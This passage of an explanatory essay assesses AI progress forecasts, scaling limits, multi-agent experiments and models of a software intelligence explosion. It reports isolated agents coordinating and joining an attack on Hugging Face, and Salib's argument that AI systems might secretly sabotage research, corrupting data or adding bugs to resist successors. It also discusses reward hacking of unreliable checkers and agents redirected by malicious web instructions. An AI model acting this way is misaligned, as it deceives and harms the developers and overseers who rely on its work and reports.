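Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He attributed the difference to more computing power and better algorithms, which each multiplied effective compute by about three a year, and to "unhobbling", his term for changes such as letting a model reason at length or use tools. If these trends continued, he expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

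His growth rate is also about tenfold a year, but it doesn't independently support the figure from Genewein and colleagues, who cite him for the idea of multiplying the factors together. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was growth by a factor of about 100,000. Over four years, Genewein and colleagues' cautious rate gives a factor of 10,000, and their higher estimate of algorithmic progress gives about 250,000.

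With about a year of the forecast left, the inputs have grown roughly as he expected. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Models have gone far beyond high-school level in mathematics, but their record in research work is more mixed. OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of the company's longer research tasks in October 2026, so they would have to improve quickly to do a researcher's whole job by the end of 2027.

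Aschenbrenner was right to stress unhobbling, since many recent gains came from long reasoning and tools. His comparison of models to students at different school levels now fits less well, because models can prove open conjectures but fail at routine office work, and no high-school student has that mix of abilities. Extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-4 also gives little evidence about how the trend will change later, and none about what happens above the human level.

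### Chips, energy and memory

Money only helps if developers can turn it into working data centres. Suppose a company's data centres draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If their power use multiplied by 2.5 each year, in line with spending, they would draw 39 gigawatts after four years, more than Britain's average electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce this, but the company would still need power stations, transmission lines and chip factories, all of which take years to build. Genewein and colleagues mention data centres in orbit as a way to avoid some of these limits, though rocket launches could damage the ozone layer and crowded orbits would make collisions more likely.

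Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, is a less obvious limit. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, one of Nvidia's H100 chips has to read all 70 billion bytes to write one token for one user, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle over 99% of the time.

Operators get round the delay of reading a model's weights by serving many users at once, so that each reading produces a token for every user. This makes it cheap to run many copies of a model but doesn't make any copy faster. Connections between chips cause similar delays during training, when thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step. With present hardware, then, developers can increase the number of human-level copies more easily than their speed.

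Developers can also reduce the computation needed for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, so a model with a trillion weights uses a fraction of them at a time. Together, limits on money, chips and energy could greatly slow the tenfold trend within a few years, though there is no inherent reason for any of these limits to coincide with human-level ability.

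### Additions to the transformer

Most researchers working on new methods are trying to extend large pretrained transformers. Genewein and colleagues discuss three additions that could matter both for reaching AGI and for going beyond it.

**Learning after deployment.** Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. An agent that spends a month on a project can keep notes, but the model itself doesn't learn from the work. Further training could fix this, but new learning tends to overwrite old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Solving this problem could take a human-level system well beyond human ability. A million copies that each did one day's work would together gather about 2,700 years of experience, and every copy could learn from all of it.

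**Longer memory.** A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Designs such as Mamba and S4 keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary has to leave things out. Retrieval instead keeps documents in a separate store and fetches relevant passages as needed.

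**World models.** A system with a world model learns a compact simulation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It can then try out several plans in the simulation before choosing one. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess and Go this way, without a simulator of the rules to use in its search. LeCun's plan to build AI around such models would come close to replacing language models altogether.

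### Could the transformer need replacing?

A replacement would change the network itself or the way it learns. Researchers might use artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, or run networks on analogue chips. They might train a system by reinforcement learning from the start, instead of beginning with text prediction. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so designs far more efficient than today's are evidently possible. But Genewein and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to predict when such a breakthrough would come or what effect it would have. They expect researchers to look for replacements mainly if additions stop working.

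The best case for a replacement is that some faults may come from learning from a fixed collection of human records. Suppose a model learns from medical notes in which doctors prescribed antibiotics after seeing test results that the notes leave out. The model learns that a prescription usually means the patient has an infection. When it acts as a doctor, it may write a prescription and then treat its own decision as evidence of an infection. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would leave out the test results too.

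Genewein and colleagues list other faults that might have deep causes. Models state falsehoods confidently, perhaps because training text doesn't show how certain each claim is. Malicious instructions on a web page can redirect an agent, and this weakness may be a side effect of the model's skill at adapting its predictions to new text.

These faults have become less severe in newer models, which still use transformers. Reinforcement learning should help with the antibiotic problem, for example, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. A theoretical argument also supports the present approach. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, combines a perfect predictor with planning. Pretraining on varied data roughly approximates the predictor, and agent software can add the planning.

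Genewein and colleagues therefore know of no theoretical barrier between the present approach and ASI, though they call the argument incomplete. Its main gap is that a good approximation to AIXI may need more computation than anyone can supply. The evidence so far favours additions to the present approach, but it comes from systems that haven't yet reached human level at everything.

### How copies could outperform an organisation

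A large group of human-level AI systems might become superintelligent in Bostrom's collective sense, even if no single system became much smarter than a person. Human organisations already do this to some extent. They can design and build an airliner, for example, which no individual could do alone. A group of AI systems could have three advantages over a human organisation.

The first route is division of labour. A developer could train one copy of a human-level system as a tax specialist and another as a chemist, then make as many of each as a project needed. At present, most "specialists" in teams of AI systems are the same model with different instructions, so the gains come mainly from working in parallel.

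AI systems could also communicate much faster than people. A human chief executive can talk properly to only a few people a day, so large companies have layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every worker directly. AI agents could instead coordinate through a market, bidding for tasks and computing power.

The third advantage is the number of copies that can run at once. The strict bar for ASI requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and to do so in about one year. If 30,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they put in 600 million hours over the ten years. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, so about 68,000 copies at human speed could put in the same hours in one year. In the cautious case of fourfold growth a year, a company that could afford 1,000 copies could afford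 64,000 three years later without spending more. Genewein and colleagues also cite a rough estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into 625,000 in two years.

But the same number of hours may not produce the same results. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 8 agents have 28 possible lines of communication, while 68,000 have about 2.3 billion. Some work also can't be divided, and identical copies may all make the same mistake. Researchers have begun to measure these problems in small groups of agents.

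### Experiments with groups of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent.

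| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well at financial analysis because one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the work didn't need to be split, and spent much of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

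This is good evidence that teamwork can waste a fixed budget, but weaker evidence against large collectives, because Kim and colleagues used at most four agents and the case for collectives assumes developers will add computing power as they add copies.

More agents don't necessarily bring more independent opinions either. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from statistics. If *N* agents' answers have an average correlation *ρ*, the group is worth

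*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9, and no number of agents can be worth more than 2. In tests on hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated their answers were worth only about 1.2. On mathematics problems, 30 agents that merely reviewed their own answers were worth about 6, but with debate the figure fell to 1.8.

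Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave some agents irrelevant answers taken from other questions. On the mathematics problems, these agents did about as well as those that reviewed their own work, so the apparent benefit of debate may come mostly from taking a second look. Agreement isn't always bad, since agents that are all correct will also agree, but adding more copies of a model won't help where that model has a blind spot.

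In these experiments, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also reports that variety delays the point at which extra agents stop helping, provided the variety is among correct lines of reasoning. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the performance of teams made from a single model fell sharply on reasoning tasks once a team grew past its best size, and that teams of the smallest models got no reliable benefit. Most of this evidence comes from models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. It also comes largely from groups answering the same question, whereas members of an organisation mostly do different jobs.

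Software development is a closer comparison. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave eight web-application projects to groups of 1 to 32 agents. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. This experiment measured token use, not whether larger groups wrote better software. When Wu and colleagues organised specialists around a coordinator, quality and token use were similar to those of existing systems, but the work took longer.

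Much larger groups are possible. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes earlier work on MacNet, a system that coordinated more than a thousand agents. Its gains followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. According to METR's investigation, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Large groups can evidently organise themselves to some extent without anyone planning it. None of these experiments or incidents shows a group of agents outperforming a large human organisation across many kinds of work.

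### Are the agents' surroundings the constraint?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that developers pay too much attention to computing power and too little to the environments in which agents train and work. Websites suit people, who don't mind if a search engine shuffles its results or a shop shows an old price. An agent that has to complete a long chain of steps can fail because of any one of them. If the environment gives a correct response with probability *δ* at each step, the chance that all *k* steps go right is

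*δ*^*k*

Their example is an agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about custom features, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80%, it succeeds only 26% of the time.

This is the same arithmetic as LeCun's argument about errors in language models, except that the unreliability is in the model's surroundings rather than in the model. The same reply also partly works. If the agent can try each step twice, its chance of completing a step rises from 90% to 99%, and the purchase succeeds 94% of the time. Ding and Wang answer that time, cost and limits on access keep the number of retries small. Some steps, such as paying a supplier, are also hard to undo.

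They also argue that a more reliable environment brings exponential gains, while a more robust model brings linear gains at best. That looks wrong. If the model does its part of each step correctly with probability *m*, the chance of success is (*mδ*)^*k*, so improvements in *m* and *δ* compound in the same way.

Their point about training is stronger. An agent that learns from an unreliable checker may learn to please the checker instead of doing the job. For rewards between −1 and 1, they show that the average reward under the checker can differ from the true average by at most

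√(2*ε*)

where *ε* measures how far the checker's picture of the outcomes is from the truth. If *ε* is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2, so a measured average of 0.9 guarantees only that the true average is at least 0.7. The real gap may be much smaller, but more training against the same checker wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Ding and Wang think real marketplaces could provide better training than simulations, because a payment or delivery gives an independent check and the business pays for itself. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong but report no results from them. Both work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces. They acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for businesses buying from suppliers, and they limit the claim to tasks with outcomes that someone can verify. They present reliable environments as a complement to computing power. If they are right,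 unreliable environments could hold AI back in commerce for years while it continued to improve quickly in mathematics, where a proof checker gives the same answer every time.

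## Could AI that does AI research speed up its own improvement?

AI research is more like mathematics than commerce in that an agent can often test its own work. Developers also have detailed records of how their own staff do this research, and a commercial reason to automate it. Chan and colleagues therefore think that AI may take over AI research before most other jobs.

If it does, progress could feed on itself:

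1. AI systems do AI research.
2. The research makes the systems better at research, or cheaper to run.
3. The developer can then do more research with the same chips, and the loop starts again.

AI could also help design better chips, but manufacturers need years to bring a new chip into production, whereas a developer can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. Most recent studies therefore focus on whether progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed, which would be a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on how much improvement each new machine would add, which I. J. Good didn't specify in his 1965 argument.

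The potential workforce is very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing one by the other gives

10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers to do research. Even so, a company could give up most of these researchers and still have far more than it could ever hire.

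### When does the loop accelerate?

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Economists compare the two effects with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *S* the cumulative research effort. By the definition of *r*,

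*A* ∝ *S*^*r*

To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *S* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last. With twice the workforce, it takes 0.79 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. Mathematicians would write the same result as

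growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

where the exponent is positive if *r* is above 1 and negative if it is below.

Small differences in *r* have large effects over many rounds. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
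|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 1.8 months | 0.6 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 15 months | 65 months | 20 years |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 22 months. That can't happen, so the formula must stop working before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The model can still be useful if it describes much of the rise correctly.

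### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from past research done by people, comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Its central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

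Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets two of these beside estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and by Erdil and colleagues (2024):

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
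| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies wholly above it.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast progress could become. They allow for researchers who help or hinder each other by splitting *r* into two parts, *r* = *λ*/*β*. Here *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The pace becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

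4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So about a year and a half after full automation, developers could make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. This holds only if *r* stays at its estimated level and nothing else slows progress.

The value of *λ* looks too high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, although people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Both Tadepalli and Ord describe models in which *λ* is at most 1. If it is exactly 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which changes little. A lower *r* matters more. With *λ* still at 1, the speed-up takes about three years if *r* is 1.2 and more than seven if *r* is 1.07, so an explosion would be slow if *r* were just above the threshold.

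Chan and colleagues describe other weaknesses in these estimates. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model, but existing estimates of *r* use the computing power needed to train one. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some inventions, including the transformer, help a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones, so part of the progress credited to ideas may have come from bigger computers. If so, *r* would be lower than estimated when hardware is fixed.

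Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for agents. They also treat a more capable system as if it were a larger number of researchers, but one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence against runaway growth comes from other fields. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed many more researchers than before just to keep improving at the same rate. AI researchers have used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once.

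This doesn't settle the matter, because *r* already accounts for the growing difficulty. Unlike a new drug, which doesn't produce more chemists, a more efficient model produces more AI researchers, so the workforce could grow quickly enough to compensate, though it would have to keep doing so. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's point that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and they expect the growth to turn into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues also accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but don't claim to know when.

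The tenfold speed-up gives some idea of how long *r* would have to stay high. Over 8.5 doublings, software becomes about 360 times as efficient. If *λ* is 1, the speed-up takes about 12 doublings, which make software nearly 4,000 times as efficient. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, language-model software improved by a factor of about 7,000 between 2012 and 2023, so gains of that size have happened before. But nearly all of that improvement came from changes that work better at larger scales. Changes that help equally at any scale account for a factor of only about 2.6. Thorstad's doubt therefore seems most serious for a developer that keeps its hardware fixed.

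### Better AI and cheaper AI

A single measure of research labour has an odd consequence. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model with two separate kinds of progress:

- Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
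- Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Improving only efficiency or only capability isn't enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks AI can't, which slows the rest of the research. With the central values in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

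An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to keep ahead of the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli works out a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, AI gets about 2.51 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.36 times a year. The return is

log 2.51 / log 2.36 ≈ 1.07

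which is barely above the threshold.

For capability, nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, it follows that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The return is

*k* × *s* × *g*_h / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

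The symbols mean the following:

- *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rare. The 60% figure comes from 1 − 2^(−*k*).
- *s* is the share of the horizon's growth that comes from better software instead of more computing power.
- *g*_h and *g*_R are the growth rates of the horizon and of research staff, measured on a logarithmic scale.
- *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The harder this is, the less each newly automated task helps, because the tasks that people still do hold research back more.

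All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. The capability and efficiency returns were both above 1 in 49% of them. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produced an explosion, compared with none of the slowest fifth. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 1.1-fold a year, counting only changes that help at any scale, to more than threefold, based on the price of running openly available models.

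The model also uses METR's tasks to represent AI research, although they are tidier than most of it. Only the growth of the horizon enters the formula, so a horizon that is always ten times too long would give the same answer. But the result would be wrong if AI improved more slowly on messy work than on tidy work.

### Does research need ever more computing power?

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for their experiments, and if the amount of hardware is fixed, a larger workforce would have to share the same chips.

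How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like

research output = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The equal weights are for illustration. If *ρ* is below zero, each input becomes less useful without more of the other. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to nothing, and research output can't rise above (½)^(1/*ρ*).

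| *ρ* | Most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports a similar ceiling of about 30 times today's pace for a *ρ* of −0.2. With a ceiling of 30, progress could not accelerate forever but could still become ten times as fast for a while, which a ceiling of 2 would prevent.

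Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a formula like this one. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. More efficient software wouldn't help by itself, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the largest runs by the same factor.

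It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. They might, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a very large one. But scaling laws already let developers predict some results of large runs from small ones, and a huge AI workforce might find better ways to do this. It could also design experiments more carefully or look for improvements that need no experiments, such as a mathematical shortcut.

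Including computing power as an input can change the estimate of *r*. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post describes a version of the model in which experiments contribute about two-thirds of research output and labour one-third. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. This cuts *r* by a factor of about three, to below 1. The optimistic estimates of *r* therefore depend heavily on leaving computing power out. This is probably the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and nobody outside the companies has the data to settle it.

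### What the companies measure

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is already automated comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share would reach 80% if engineers wrote as much code as before and AI added four times as much, or if the total stayed the same and AI replaced four-fifths of their work. The figure therefore doesn't show that engineers became five times as productive.

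Anthropic's other main figure is more relevant. The company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude worked with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has published only the totals, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted.

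A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it may speed up research only modestly. If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real figure could be higher, since AI also helps people with the remaining work, or lower, since people have to check AI's work.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. That is far from full automation, and no independent measurement supports the claim.

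Other results are mixed. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety research, and sometimes predicted more accurately than people which research ideas would work. An automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

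If AI were speeding up its own development, models should improve faster. The ability scores of Anthropic's models grew almost twice as fast after October 2025 as before, according to METR's study of the company. But developers also added chips and staff, so the faster growth doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI doing research.

Nine economists, led by Tom Cunningham, studied when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training hardware. Two of them introduce their paper in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite the paper for the judgement that the gains from automation haven't reached that threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also writes of fully autonomous AI development that "we are not there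 yet".

### Tasks that resist automation

AI might take over most research tasks but leave a few that only people can do. Those tasks could then limit the speed of research, just as waiting for experiments can. If they took up 10% of the original working time, research could become at most ten times as fast.

Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples from a tree. AI can reach apples up to a certain height, and there is no shortage of AI pickers. Once they have picked all the apples they can reach, adding more pickers of the same height doesn't help, and progress depends on how quickly AI grows taller. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about their model, says that experiments over the next year or two would probably show diminishing returns because they would test AI that can't yet do the whole job. Those results wouldn't tell researchers what would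 happen once AI could do the whole job.

The usual reply is that the set of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. Davidson and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which AI speeds up both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson's team found growth could in principle explode despite the bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. It puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but in its model extra AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, even if human labour never grows. If tasks that still need humans can hold up the rest, adding AI workers achieves less and less, and only rapid automation of new tasks can make up for it. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to AI research,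 where people may have to approve an expensive training run or choose which question to study. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

### How long does each round take?

Even if research were fully automated, each cycle of improvement would take time, which Ord calls the generation time. It ranges from decades for new chip-making methods to months for pretraining a model and seconds for changing the software around an agent. The fast cycles improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower cycles continued too.

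The formula for *r* ignores the generation time and treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that this makes an infinite explosion look easier than it is. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if no round can take less than, say, a week, only a limited number fit into any period, and growth can't become infinite however much each round adds. It can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

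Training runs are the most obvious delay, since they can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If developers had to wait three months for each new model, they would need to make each one about 100 times as efficient as the last to maintain that pace, which seems very hard to sustain.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving an existing model with further reinforcement learning or better tools, or by training more efficiently, so that a shorter run reaches a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off.

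Ord also points out that the standard models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence itself. A company with unlimited copies of an AI system might still make little progress on problems where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. The standard models could also underestimate progress, because they mostly leave out developers' ability to use their researchers to make AI more intelligent.

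### Would AI systems want better successors?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that the loop could stall for a different reason. A more capable successor could threaten the AI system that made it, much as superintelligence could threaten people, so the system might choose not to build one. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a capable system to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib doesn't claim that AI systems have fears or desires, only that a system pursuing goals would act as if it did.

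The threat arises because training doesn't reliably produce the goals a designer intends. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys it didn't need. A system that trained its successor on its own reward could similarly produce one with goals it didn't intend, and the successor would be better at achieving them.

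Salib thinks that understanding this danger is easier than improving AI, which in turn is easier than making sure that an improved system keeps the right goals. A roughly human-level system would therefore see the risk before it could remove it, and would have reason to wait. On this view, progress would level off near the human level, at least if the AI systems had any influence over it. They might even cooperate to hold back human researchers, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their programs.

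He allows for important exceptions. People might build tool-like systems that do AI research without being aware of any goals of their own. People might also push AI past the human level themselves, or let millions of human-level copies work together.

Developers are already close to the first exception. They only need a model that does the research tasks it receives, even if it has no goal of producing a better successor. Salib noted that GPT-4 could explain the risk that one AI system might pose to another, yet GPT-4's successors now help to build the next generation. Understanding the argument evidently isn't enough to make a system refuse. It would also need lasting goals that it acted to protect, and a developer that noticed the refusal would probably retrain or replace it.

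Hidden resistance would be harder to deal with. If a system secretly spoiled experiments, as Salib describes, its developer might see only that progress had slowed and conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

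## How much time would pass between AGI and superintelligence?

AI systems that help to build better successors could get from human level to superintelligence within months. If each round brings a smaller gain than the last, or the systems have to wait for experiments, it could take decades. Researchers call this period the takeoff, but they disagree on what counts as fast. Bostrom's 2014 book used "fast" for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days and "slow" for one of decades or centuries. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

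The length of the takeoff matters partly because rival developers are often only months apart. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap in ability between a leading system and one a few months behind. If developers could make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of today's progress. Ord also worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

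How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. One person might expect AGI in 2045 and superintelligence six months later, while another might think AGI is already here and superintelligence is 40 years away.

### The same history can give months or decades

Suppose, for illustration, that AI develops like this:

| Year | What the best system can do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | discuss almost any subject |
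| 2027 | match the median person at most cognitive tasks |
| 2031 | match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 2032 | far surpass the best person at every cognitive task |
| 2045 | outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything |

Forecasters could agree about every event in the table and still disagree about how long the takeoff lasts, because they define its start and end differently. It lasts one year if measured from top-expert ability to the point when AI far surpasses every individual. It lasts 18 years by the definitions of Genewein and colleagues, who measure from the ability of the median person to that of large organisations. Someone who thinks GPT-4 was already AGI would count 22 years.

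Forecasters have mostly dealt with this by dropping the word AGI and naming particular milestones, usually ones to do with AI research.

### The AI 2027 forecast

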